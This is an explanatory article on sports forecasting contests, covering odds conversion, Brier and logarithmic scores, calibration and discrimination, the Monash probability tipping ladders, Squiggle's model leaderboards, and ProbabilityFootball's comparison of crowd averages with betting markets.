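# Sports prediction contests: what they show about calibration, crowd forecasts and human baselines for AI

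## How sports forecasts are collected and scored

Sports forecasters predict the result of a game or tournament before it begins, either by naming a winner or by stating how likely each result is. People do this for fun in office contests, for prizes in online competitions and for money with bookmakers. Many of these contests have years of records, which economists, psychologists and statisticians use to study how well ordinary people judge chances. Researchers now also ask language models to forecast the same games, and use the human forecasts as a human baseline for scoring the models.

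Sport suits research on forecasting because games are far more frequent than presidential elections and have deep, mature betting markets. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) gave these reasons for studying sport and films in *Prediction Without Markets*, although they thought markets on politics and policy were arguably of more interest. Their data covered more than 7,000 NFL games and nearly 20,000 baseball games. Results also arrive within hours and are rarely disputed, whereas judges may disagree about whether a ceasefire "held". Most of the useful information, such as past results, injuries and odds, is public, so a good record mostly reflects good judgment rather than private knowledge.

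### Four ways to record a forecast

A tip is any forecast entered in a contest, and in the simplest contests entrants tip only the winners. *Footy tipping*, from the VGCCC, the gambling regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, describes entrants picking the winning team of each game in a round and earning points when they are right. Under the rules at AWS Australia, a correct tip earns one point, a perfect round earns two more, a drawn game earns nothing, and a guess at the winning margin of one game breaks ties. These tips do not record confidence, so an entrant who thinks a team has a 51% chance of winning submits the same tip as one who thinks it has a 95% chance.

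Counting only correct tips can hide large differences in how well tipsters assign probabilities. Squiggle, a website that compares Australian football tipsters, reports both their correct tips and their "bits", a logarithmic score for their stated probabilities in which higher is better. In its 2024 table, one tipster has 137 correct tips and 17.28 bits, while an entry called Punters has 136 correct tips and 28.86 bits.

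Contests that ask for probabilities record how confident each entrant is. Monash University runs three competitions on Australian football: one for winners, one for probabilities, and one for the winning margin with a standard deviation. An entrant with no view can enter 0.5 in the probability competition and score zero whatever the result, but Monash notes that the winners-only competition has no way to "sit on the fence". A probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so a 60% forecast made after a week of study looks the same as one made because home teams usually win.

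In a bracket pool, entrants predict every game of a knockout tournament before it starts, which means 63 games for 64 teams. A late-round pick is correct only if the team also wins all its earlier games, so if a favored team loses its first game, every later pick of that team is wrong too. Entrants also cannot express how confident they are in a pick. When a prize goes to the best entry in a large pool, they have a reason to pick teams they do not think are most likely to win.

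Bettors stake money on their forecasts. In *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) distinguish the pari-mutuel system used at racetracks, which pools all stakes and shares them among the winners after a deduction, from the fixed odds of modern online bookmakers, where later bets do not change an agreed payout. A single bet shows little about the probability the bettor has in mind, since the bettor may only have found the odds good enough or may support the team. The odds are more informative, and researchers usually use the closing odds, the last ones offered before the event starts.

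American bookmakers often quote a point spread instead, the winning margin that should make a bet on either side about even. The spread gives much the same information as odds on the winner. Goel and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 7,152 NFL games to turn spreads into chances of a home win. On 494 games for which they also had odds on the winner, the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.99.

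### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds give the total that a winning $1 bet pays back, stake included. At odds of 1.80, a bet breaks even in the long run if it wins 1 time in 1.80, or 55.6% of the time, so the inverse of the odds is a first guess at the probability. Take a soccer match with odds of 1.80 on a home win, 3.60 on a draw and 4.80 on an away win:

| Result | Decimal odds | Inverse | Implied probability |
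|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.80 | 0.556 | 53.3% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 0.278 | 26.7% |
| Away win | 4.80 | 0.208 | 20.0% |
| Sum | | 1.042 | 100% |

The inverses add up to more than 1, and the excess, here 0.042, is the overround. Hegarty and Whelan use the word for the whole sum. The excess reflects the bookmaker's margin. One divided by 1.042 is 0.96, so a bettor with no special insight should expect to get back about 96 cents of each dollar bet. Dividing each inverse by the sum removes the margin and gives the implied probabilities in the last column.

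Odds in other notations must first be converted to decimal odds. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of the Boston Celtics, whom the bookmaker FanDuel offered at +390 to win the 2023 NBA title. A winning $100 bet would have returned the stake plus $390, so the decimal odds were 4.90 and their inverse was 20.4%, before scaling the inverse odds for all teams to sum to 100%.

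Dividing the implied probabilities by their sum assumes that the bookmaker takes the same margin on every result, but bookmakers tend to take more on unlikely winners. Hegarty and Whelan checked the assumption on 84,230 European soccer matches. The odds implied an average loss of 6.5% for bettors; the actual loss, averaged over all the bets on offer, was 7.8%. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that economists who use the probabilities to measure how uncertain a contest is can reach contradictory conclusions depending on the conversion method.

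The choice of conversion method matters much less for scoring forecasters. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared five methods on 90,014 soccer matches. One of them, the power method, raises all the inverse odds to a common power chosen so that they sum to 1. In the match above it gives 54.2%, 26.3% and 19.5%. With odds from the bookmaker Bet365, the power method had an average logarithmic score of 1.0033, and dividing the inverses by their sum had 1.0037, where lower is better. That difference of 0.0004 is tiny compared with the roughly 0.095 by which both methods beat a forecast of one third for each outcome, which would score 1.0986.

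### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result.

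For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score runs from 0 for a certain forecast that is right to 1 for a certain forecast that is wrong, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for all possible results, so it runs from 0 to 2. Soccer forecasts usually need this version because a match has three possible results. If the home team wins the match above, the implied probabilities score 0.467² + 0.267² + 0.200² = 0.329; if the away team wins, they score 0.996. A forecast that gives each result a probability of 1/3 always scores 2/3.

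Studies report Brier scores on different scales, so their numbers aren't always directly comparable. Brier's ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19 in his version, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the two-way scale, these scores are halved to 0.095 and 0.21. Goel and colleagues report the square root of the two-way score, so their 0.46 for the Las Vegas betting market on NFL games is a two-way score of about 0.21.

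Brier's remedy works because the score is proper, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the home team will win with probability *q* but states *p*. The expected two-way score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term of the second line, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The square is essential because, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and result would reward extreme forecasts. The same person would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

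The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. With natural logarithms, the score in the soccer match is 0.63 for a home win, 1.32 for a draw and 1.61 for an away win. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits. A forecaster who gives zero probability to a result that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so contests and researchers usually expect forecasters to give every result some probability.

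*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects this score to Kelly betting, which means staking the share of one's bank that makes it grow fastest. If a bookmaker offers even money and the true chance of winning is 60%, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bank, and the expected growth is about 2% a bet. This growth rate equals the expected difference between the logarithmic scores of a 60% forecast and a 50% one.

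Every proper score gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true probability, but two proper scores can rank a pair of flawed forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that even infinite data will not settle which of the two is better. Suppose favorites win nine games out of ten, one forecaster gives them 99% each time and another gives them 75%. The overconfident forecaster has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.098 to 0.113. The cautious one has the better logarithmic score, 0.40 to 0.47, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a 99% forecast when the favorite loses. Of the two large public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

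Constantinou and Fenton argue in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* that scores for soccer forecasts should take the order of outcomes into account, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. If the home team wins, they want a forecast of 60% home, 30% draw and 10% away to beat one of 60% home, 10% draw and 30% away. The Brier and logarithmic scores rate the two forecasts equally. They prefer the ranked probability score, which compares running totals of the probabilities (home, then home plus draw) with the same totals for the actual result. It gives the first forecast 0.085 and the second 0.125, where lower is better.

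Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argued that a single result cannot show which forecast was better. If the home team's true chance was 90%, a forecast of 90% was the best one available, even though a forecast of 100% scores better whenever the home team wins. In Wheatcroft's simulations, the logarithmic score identified a perfect forecaster faster than the Brier score or the ranked probability score. The argument seems right about single matches, and the simulations are a decent reason to prefer the logarithmic score, though all three scores are proper and the ranked probability score remains popular in soccer research.

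### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, instead of giving every event the same probability.

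Suppose three people forecast the same 100 games, of which the home team wins 60. Ann gives the home team a 60% chance every time. Ben gives it 80% in 50 games, and it wins 40 of them. He gives it 40% in the other 50, and it wins 20. Cara divides the games the same way but says 90% and 30%. Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts don't help predict which games the home team will win. Cara discriminates as well as Ben but is overconfident.

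The Brier score splits into parts that measure these differences. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the standard version, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the *N* forecasts by the probability stated. Let *n*ₖ be the number of forecasts in group *k*, *P*ₖ the probability stated there, *f*ₖ the share of those events that happened, and *ō* the share of all events that happened. Then

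Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *ō*)²

uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*).

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, so a lower number is better, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, and a higher number is better. Uncertainty depends only on the game results and is largest when the home team wins half the games.

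| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Cara | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Siegert shows a simpler way to get the same numbers. If we replace each of Cara's probabilities with how often the outcome occurred when she gave it, her forecasts become Ben's and her score improves by 0.01, which is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between Ben's 0.20 and Ann's 0.24. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician with a long enough record can correct poor calibration afterwards, but no such correction can add resolution. Turning Ann's forecasts into Ben's would require knowing something about the teams.

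Real NFL forecasts show the same contrast. Goel and colleagues compared the Las Vegas market with a model that gives the home team a 58% chance in every game. Both had a calibration error of 0.02, but the market's discrimination was 0.17 and the constant model's was 0.00. These two measures are the square roots of reliability and resolution, so the market's score can be recomputed as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. That gives 0.0004 − 0.029 + 0.244 = 0.215, whose square root is the 0.46 they report. Resolution removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty, which shows how hard NFL games are to predict, even for a mature market.

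When forecasters can enter any number, they seldom repeat one exactly, so analysts round the forecasts into bins (Goel and colleagues used steps of 5%) before splitting the score into parts. The parts then no longer add up exactly to the score of the original forecasts. With many bins and few games, the observed frequency in each bin is mostly noise, so a good forecaster can look badly calibrated.

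A Brier score depends partly on how predictable the games are, so 0.20 on lopsided games may reflect less skill than 0.22 on even ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of events. Skill scores partly correct for this by measuring the share of a reference forecast's penalty that a forecaster removes. With Ann as the reference, Ben's skill is (0.24 − 0.20)/0.24, or 17%. But skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, and they do not remove luck, which over 100 games can easily outweigh a difference as small as the one between Ben and Cara.

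## The Monash probability tipping competition

Monash University in Melbourne has scored people's probabilities for Australian football games since 1995. Many entrants tip a whole season of about 200 games, and some return year after year, so the contest provides an unusually long record of individuals' probability forecasts.

According to Monash University's history of the contest, it began when Jon Oliver suggested in passing to the computer scientist David Dowe that they score football tips by the logarithm of the stated probability, a method I.J. Good had described in 1952. Dowe found a programmer, Kevin Lentin, and eight people entered the opening round, in the third or fourth week of the 1995 season. They tipped by email, and the organizers worked out the results in spreadsheets. The contest got a website in 1997. The ten best school students won prizes until the money ran out. In Monash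 University's *Footy tipping for fence sitters* (2016), Dowe recommended the contest to students at every level, from fractions to calculus. Entry is free, and people were still sending in tips in 2026.

### What a tip earns

An entrant gives one team a probability of winning, which fixes the other team's probability too. If *p* is the probability that the entrant gave to the team that won, the score in bits is

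1 + log₂ *p*.

This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed and a constant added, so that higher is better and a tip of 0.5 scores zero. In a draw the entrant gets the average of the winning and losing scores, 1 + ½ log₂[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is below zero for every tip except 0.5. A missed game also scores zero.

Darren O'Shaughnessy, who led the 2011 ladder (ranking table) after Round 23, gave Fremantle an 18% chance against Collingwood that week. Collingwood won by 80 points, so he had put 0.82 on the winner and scored 1 + log₂ 0.82 = 0.714 bits. He also gave Geelong an 83% chance against Sydney, but Sydney won by 13 points, so he scored 1 + log₂ 0.17 = −1.556 bits. He lost more on that game than he would have gained from two tips like the Collingwood one. If Geelong and Sydney had drawn, he would have lost 0.413 bits.

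The penalty for a wrong tip grows much faster than the reward for a correct one as tips get more extreme. The last column below gives the share of tips at each probability that must be correct for an entrant to match someone who always tips 0.5.

| Probability on the tipped team | Bits if it wins | Bits if it loses | Wins needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.263 | −0.322 | 55% |
| 0.70 | +0.485 | −0.737 | 60% |
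| 0.80 | +0.678 | −1.322 | 66% |
| 0.90 | +0.848 | −2.322 | 73% |
| 0.95 | +0.926 | −3.322 | 78% |
| 0.999 | +0.999 | −8.966 | 90% |

Raising a tip from 0.95 to 0.999 adds 0.07 bits to the score if the team wins and subtracts a further 5.6 if it loses. One student on a Monash University ladder tipped at 0.999 or 0.001 in all nine games of a round. The six correct tips added about 6 bits in total, and the three wrong ones subtracted about 27. Over the season the student had picked 54 winners in 81 games, or two in three, but had a total score of −156 bits.

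Dowe, Farr and colleagues (1996), in *Information-theoretic football tipping*, described the best long-run strategy as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler distance from the true probability to the tip. If a team's true chance is *q* and the entrant tips *p*, the expected score is

1 − *H*(*q*) − *D*(*q*, *p*), where

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

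*H* is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the game is, and the entrant cannot change it. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 70%, a tip of 0.70 has an expected score of 0.12 bits. An underconfident tip of 0.55 has an expected score of 0.05, and an overconfident tip of 0.90 has −0.10, which is worse than not tipping.

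A forecaster who knew each team's true chance of winning would score little per game. *The Monash Tipping Competitions*, a Matter of Stats blog post on Australian football statistics, estimates that score using chances taken from one season's bookmaker prices. The average is 0.214 bits a game, or about 46 bits over 216 games. The forecaster's expected score is zero for an evenly matched game and about 0.2 bits for a game with a 25-point favorite.

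### Boldness

Monash prints two other figures beside each entrant's total. Boldness, which Graham Farr introduced in 1997, is the score that the entrant's probabilities imply minus the score the entrant actually got.

To work it out for one game, let *p* be the tip on a team and let *r* be 1 if that team won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a draw. An entrant who believes *p* expects to score *p*(1 + log₂ *p*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + log₂(1 − *p*)). The actual score is the same expression with *r* in place of the two weights *p*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

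(*p* − *r*) × log₂[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

and boldness is the sum of this over all the games tipped. For O'Shaughnessy's tip on Geelong it is 0.83 × 2.29 = 1.90. For the tip on Collingwood it is −0.18 × 2.19 = −0.39. Right tips on favorites pull the total down a little, and wrong ones push it up a lot. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the two kinds cancel out in the long run. A total above zero means that the entrant scored less than expected and should move tips towards 0.5. A total below zero means that the tips were too cautious.

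A 10-point error in a probability affects the score much more near 100% than near 50%. An entrant who gives 60% to teams that win 70% of the time would score about −13 over 216 games, while one who gives 90% to teams that win 80% of the time would score about +68. Caution therefore never leads to an extreme total, and the size of a negative total doesn't reliably show how cautious an entrant was.

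Luck also affects the total. If an entrant gives the favorite 70% in all 216 games and those probabilities are exactly right, the standard deviation of the entrant's boldness is about 8, so a result anywhere between −16 and +16 would be unremarkable. If the tips are all at 90% and are also exactly right, the range widens to about ±27.

### Korb's calibration measure

Kevin Korb, also at Monash, added the other figure because he thought entrants needed to know the limits of their knowledge as well as the game. He cited psychologists' findings that events people rate as 90% likely happen markedly less often than that. Under a logarithmic score, he wrote, a fairly ignorant but well calibrated tipster could beat a knowledgeable but badly calibrated one.

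Korb's calibration measure takes the gap between each probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), squares the gaps, adds them up, divides by one less than the number of games, and takes the square root. This formula reproduces the figures on the ladders. For example, after the first two games of one season, an entrant who had tipped 0.4 on a team that lost and 0.6 on a team that won had a calibration of √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.566 and a boldness of −0.468. Korb interprets 0 as perfect prediction, about ½ as the score of people who know nothing and know it, and anything higher as poor calibration.

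The name is misleading because this measure is very nearly the square root of the Brier score, so it mixes calibration with discrimination. Ann and Ben, the imaginary forecasters whose probabilities matched the frequencies perfectly, would score 0.49 and 0.45 over their 100 games. Cara, who was overconfident, would score 0.46 and look better calibrated than Ann.

The calibration measure squares the gaps, so it also misses the kind of error that ruins scores in this contest. In 2024 one entrant finished on −36 bits with a calibration figure of 0.498, the same figure as the computer tipper that enters 0.5 for every game and always scores zero.

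Korb knew that his measure could not distinguish overconfidence from timidity. He suggested calculating it separately for lost and won games and treating a positive difference, losses minus wins, as a sign of overconfidence. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can also get a positive difference. Someone who gives 70% to teams that win exactly 70% of the time misses by 0.70 in the losses and 0.30 in the wins, a difference of +0.40. Boldness is the safer test because its expected value for that forecaster is zero.

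### Too bold or too cautious

The final 2024 ladder has 143 entrants besides the site's own computer tippers. By the boldness figure, 90 were too bold, 44 were too cautious, and 9 were at exactly zero because they had tipped 0.5 every time. On the 2011 Monash University ladder, after 179 games, more entrants were too cautious (71) than too bold (53), and 6 were at zero.

The tippers probably did not become overconfident in between. Everyone in the contest forecasts the same games, so a season full of upsets makes almost everyone look overconfident at once. A computer tipper called Weighted blends other forecasts and is a fair gauge of how often the expected team won.

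| Season | Games so far | Winners named by Weighted | Leader's bits | Leader's bits per game | Too cautious, of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 179 | 77% | 51.0 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 2023 | 162 | 70% | 34.4 | 0.21 | 9 |
| 2024 | 216 | 65% | 33.2 | 0.15 | 3 |

O'Shaughnessy's boldness in 2011 was −10.7, meaning that he earned 10.7 bits more than his own probabilities implied. He also averaged more per game than the hypothetical perfect forecaster had on another season's prices, but high totals were easier to reach in 2011 because favorites kept winning.

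The leaders also look cautious partly because the ladder ranks people by actual score. Boldness is calculated by subtracting that score, so a leader who had some luck will tend to look too cautious. In 2024 the winner, Andrew Whelan, had a boldness of +3.0, and nobody in the top ten was further than 9 from zero. Luck could easily produce figures this far from zero for someone whose probabilities are right.

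Overconfidence is much easier to establish at the bottom of the ladder. Eighteen entrants in 2024 had a boldness above +30, which chance can hardly explain. The highest was +97, and the lowest on the ladder was −12.1. Many of the eighteen could pick winners. One of them named 134 in 216 games, only five fewer than Whelan, but scored −22.5 bits against Whelan's +33.2. The computer tipper that always backs the home team named 120 winners in 212 games but scored +3.1 bits because its probabilities stayed modest. It is an example of Korb's ignorant but well calibrated tipster, and it beat a more knowledgeable one.

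### Entrants against the computer tippers

The computer tippers follow simple published rules. LadderRank, for example, backs the team with more points in the season's standings. If that team has 40 points and its opponent has 20, the tip is (40 + 4)/(40 + 20 + 8), or 65%. Of the 143 entrants in 2024, 80 tipped at least 200 of the 216 games, and 26 tipped fewer than 50. Entrants who stop tipping stop gaining or losing bits, so the table counts how many of those 80 beat each rule and leaves out the other entrants.

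| Computer tipper | Basis of its probability | Bits in 2024 | Regulars ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | A blend of other forecasts | 28.8 | 7 of 80 |
| EloHomeAway | Chess-style team ratings plus home advantage | 19.2 | 47 of 80 |
| LadderRank | Points in the season's standings | 17.4 | 50 of 80 |
| HomeTeam | How often home teams have won so far | 3.1 | 69 of 80 |
| FenceSitter | 0.5 for every game | 0.0 | 71 of 80 |

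More than half of the 80 regular entrants did better than a reasonable rating formula, a creditable result for a free contest, but nine would have done better by tipping 0.5 all year. Of the 80, 53 were too bold and 27 too cautious, about the same two-to-one ratio as among all entrants.

These 80 entrants are not typical football followers, because they chose a contest that asks for probabilities and scores them in bits, which must put off most people who just want to pick winners. A few entered more than once under different aliases. Several of the leaders also did not rely on unaided judgment. Wheelo Ratings, Live Ladders (O'Shaughnessy again), Data by Josh and AFLalytics, which finished first, second, third and seventh in 2024, all publish statistical models of the sport, so that year's ladder is not a record of human judgment alone.

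Tips also don't always reflect what entrants believe. Honest tips give the best expected score, but near the end of a season some entrants have nothing to lose by taking a risk. In the last game of 2024, the Grand Final between Sydney and Brisbane, Weighted gave Sydney a 48% chance, while four entrants put 99% or more on one team. Probably none of them was that sure, and three of the four were wrong and lost 5.6 bits or more each.

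An experiment avoids some of these problems because the experimenter can decide who takes part and require a forecast for every game, so the results do not depend on who signs up or keeps going. Winkler's *Probabilistic Prediction* (1971) used this approach to study probability forecasts for American football games more than two decades before the Monash contest began. The Monash ladders have other strengths, chiefly the number of games each person tips and the penalty for a careless 99% forecast.

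### The betting market and the statistical models

Monash's ladders include both people and models, while Squiggle's leaderboards list only models, plus a line called Punters for the betting market. Both sites score in bits, and in 2024 both covered all 216 games, so their totals can be compared. Punters scored 28.86 bits, which ranked tenth of 30 lines on the Squiggle (2024) leaderboard and would have ranked eighth on the Monash ladder, which had 143 entrants.

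The market did better in 2025. Max Barry, who runs Squiggle, published that year's table with a post in *Squiggle Football* (Barry, 2025). After the 207 games before the finals, Punters, the market's line, had the highest score of 28 lines with 52.46 bits, ahead of a model called The Cruncher on 51.66. The gap is less than 0.004 bits a game, so the best models were about as good as the market that year. Punters also led on bits early in Round 15 of 2026, with 31.00 to the best model's 30.10. But nine lines beat the market in 2024, and in 2025 it came seventh at predicting winning margins.

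Squiggle prefers to judge long-run skill by the average error in the predicted margin rather than the number of winners, because a model is less likely to have a lucky season on margin error. Each year it uses this measure to choose ten models, and it averages their tips to form a line called s10. A separate line, Aggregate, averages all the models and Punters too, according to Squiggle's *introducing s10*. Squiggle's *AFL Prediction & Analysis* (2026) reports that s10 beat 26 of 28 models on margin error in 2026, 20 of 25 in 2025 and 20 of 27 in 2024. Only Wheelo Ratings and AFLalytics did better in 2026. Wheelo Ratings has beaten the average in three years, so at least one model seems to have skill that averaging does not match.

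The same review gives an example of caution lowering a score. Drop Kick Data and Holy Grail Ratings each picked 163 winners in 2026, but Drop Kick Data won the title on bits because Holy Grail called games toss-ups so readily that its correct tips scored few bits.

Squiggle estimates that its model picks winners about as well as backing the favorite every week. It expects the model to do better than an average human tipper and slightly worse than an informed one.

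Bookmakers publish odds before every game, which makes it hard to tell how much the Monash entrants know about football. One of Monash's own computer tippers only converts these odds into probabilities. An entrant can do the same, or adjust the odds for a late injury, and the ladder does not show who did this and who relied on independent judgment. In 2024, someone who knew nothing about Australian football could have finished in the top ten by entering the market's probabilities each week.

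## ProbabilityFootball: crowd averages against markets

ProbabilityFootball was a free online contest in which people gave each NFL team a probability of winning its next game. Brian Galebach ran it as part of ProbabilitySports, a group of contests that closed after the 2007–08 season. By 2004 ProbabilityFootball had 2,231 entrants, many times more than the Monash contest, and every game drew hundreds of tips. Researchers could therefore compare the crowd's average tip on each game with the price in a betting market, which combines many people's opinions in a different way.

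### The contest and its scoring rule

Entrants had until noon, U.S. Eastern time, on the day of a game to enter a probability. If *ℓ* is the probability an entrant gave to the team that lost, the score was

100 − 400*ℓ*².

This is the two-way Brier score, reversed and rescaled so that higher is better and a 50% tip always scores zero. The rule is proper. A 60% tip scored 36 points if the team won and −44 if it lost, and a 90% tip scored 96 or −224. The worst possible score for one game was −300, whereas the Monash rule sets no limit on the penalty.

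*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) found that most entrants finished below zero over the 1,319 games of the 2000 to 2004 seasons. The median final score was between −684 and −275 in each season, and the mean was between −1,792 and −944. A typical entrant would have done better by entering 50% for every game, or by entering nothing, since the contest treated a missing tip as 50%. Dani and colleagues attributed the low scores to entrants giving probabilities close to 0% or 100% in too many games, though many of them often picked winners.

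The prizes may have made this worse. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005), in *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, point out that only the top few entrants won anything, so anyone who wanted a prize had a reason to submit riskier forecasts than their honest ones. They suggest a lottery instead, with each entrant's chance of winning proportional to their score.

### The 2003 experiment

Economists often argue that markets forecast well because traders risk their own money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this by entering two markets in the contest as contestants. On both, traders bought and sold contracts that paid 100 if a team won and nothing if it lost, so a price of 65 implied about a 65% chance of winning. TradeSports used real money, while NewsFutures used play money and let its richest players bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars.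 The researchers used the last price before noon on each game day, without the traders' knowledge.

The experiment covered 1,947 human entrants and 208 games in the first 14 weeks of the 2003 season. After week 14, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th. The average of all the entrants' tips ranked 39th, ahead of about 98% of the entrants. By the end of the 21-week season, NewsFutures had moved up to 6th and TradeSports to 8th.

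| Measure | Crowd average | TradeSports | NewsFutures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| Contest points per game (higher is better) | 9.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used a randomization test to check whether luck could explain these gaps. They randomly swapped the two forecasters' numbers, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. In contest points, NewsFutures' lead over the crowd average was larger than 99.0% of the shuffled gaps, and TradeSports' lead was larger than 91.8%. The gap between the two markets was larger than only 1.2% of the shuffled gaps. Squared error and the logarithmic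 score gave almost the same percentages.

So play money did as well as real money, at least for these games. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects canceled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people whose wealth has nothing to do with forecasting. On NewsFutures, traders could become rich only by forecasting well. They also note that NFL fans already have plenty of information and motivation without a financial stake. Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures, and a real difference of a point per game could easily go undetected in 208 games, so "no large difference" describes the result better than "a proven tie". *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites later research in which real money improved accuracy for events other than sport.

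The two markets' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, so they were not simply copying the same odds. Buying on one site when the other's price was higher, and selling when it was lower, would have earned 4.8% on TradeSports and 8.0% on NewsFutures, if trades could still be made at the last price. Both strategies would have been profitable, which suggests that the best forecast lay between the two prices.

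### How far ahead were the markets?

The crowd average that finished 39th included a 50% tip for every entrant who had skipped a game, and these filler tips pulled the average towards 50%. Chen and colleagues left them out when they studied 210 games from the same season, between late September and late December. On these, NewsFutures averaged 15.4 points a game, TradeSports 15.3 and the crowd average 13.1. Chen and colleagues found no significant differences, and they attributed the change from the earlier result to the handling of skipped games.

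Missing tips are probably only part of the explanation. NewsFutures' lead fell only from 3.1 points a game to 2.4, but the confidence in that lead fell from 99% to 27%. Treating the two forecasters as if they had tipped different games gives a confidence of about 27%, because each average has a standard error of nearly 5 points and a gap of 2.4 is small by comparison. But they tipped the same games, and an upset lowers both scores. Comparing them game by game removes most of that shared luck. If the game-by-game differences varied about as much as in the earlier experiment, NewsFutures' lead would still be near the 95% level, and TradeSports' lead near 80%.

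The markets' lead also depends on which weeks are counted. For the whole 2003 season, Dani and colleagues report 3,389 points for NewsFutures, 3,359 for TradeSports and 3,298 for the crowd average without filler tips, so NewsFutures led the crowd average by about a third of a point a game. The markets were probably a little better than the crowd average in 2003, by 0.001 to 0.008 on the two-way Brier scale.

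### Eight seasons against Las Vegas

Goel and colleagues had much more data, with 1.4 million tips on 2,017 games from the 2000 to 2007 seasons, or about 700 a game. They compared the unweighted average of these tips with the Las Vegas betting market, TradeSports and three cheaper sources of forecasts.

One was a poll of paid respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. In each of 15 weeks of the 2008 season, Goel and colleagues asked 100 people how likely one team was to beat the other in every upcoming game, and paid them 3 cents a forecast whether or not it was any good. They averaged only the answers from respondents who called themselves confident. Another source was the win-loss model, which has three parameters. It gives the home team a probability of

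0.58 + (*R*ₕ − *R*ₐ)/2,

where 0.58 is the long-run share of games that home teams win, and *R*ₕ and *R*ₐ are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won. If the home team has won 10 of 16 and the visitors 6 of 16, the forecast is 0.58 + 0.125, or 70.5%. The baseline model is the constant 58% forecast.

| Source | Calibration error | Discrimination | Root mean squared error |
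|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| ProbabilitySports crowd average | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Paid online respondents | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Baseline model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The differences in the last column are small. People who earned 3 cents a forecast, with no penalty for bad ones, came within 0.01 of a market where gamblers bet more than a billion dollars on football in 2008.

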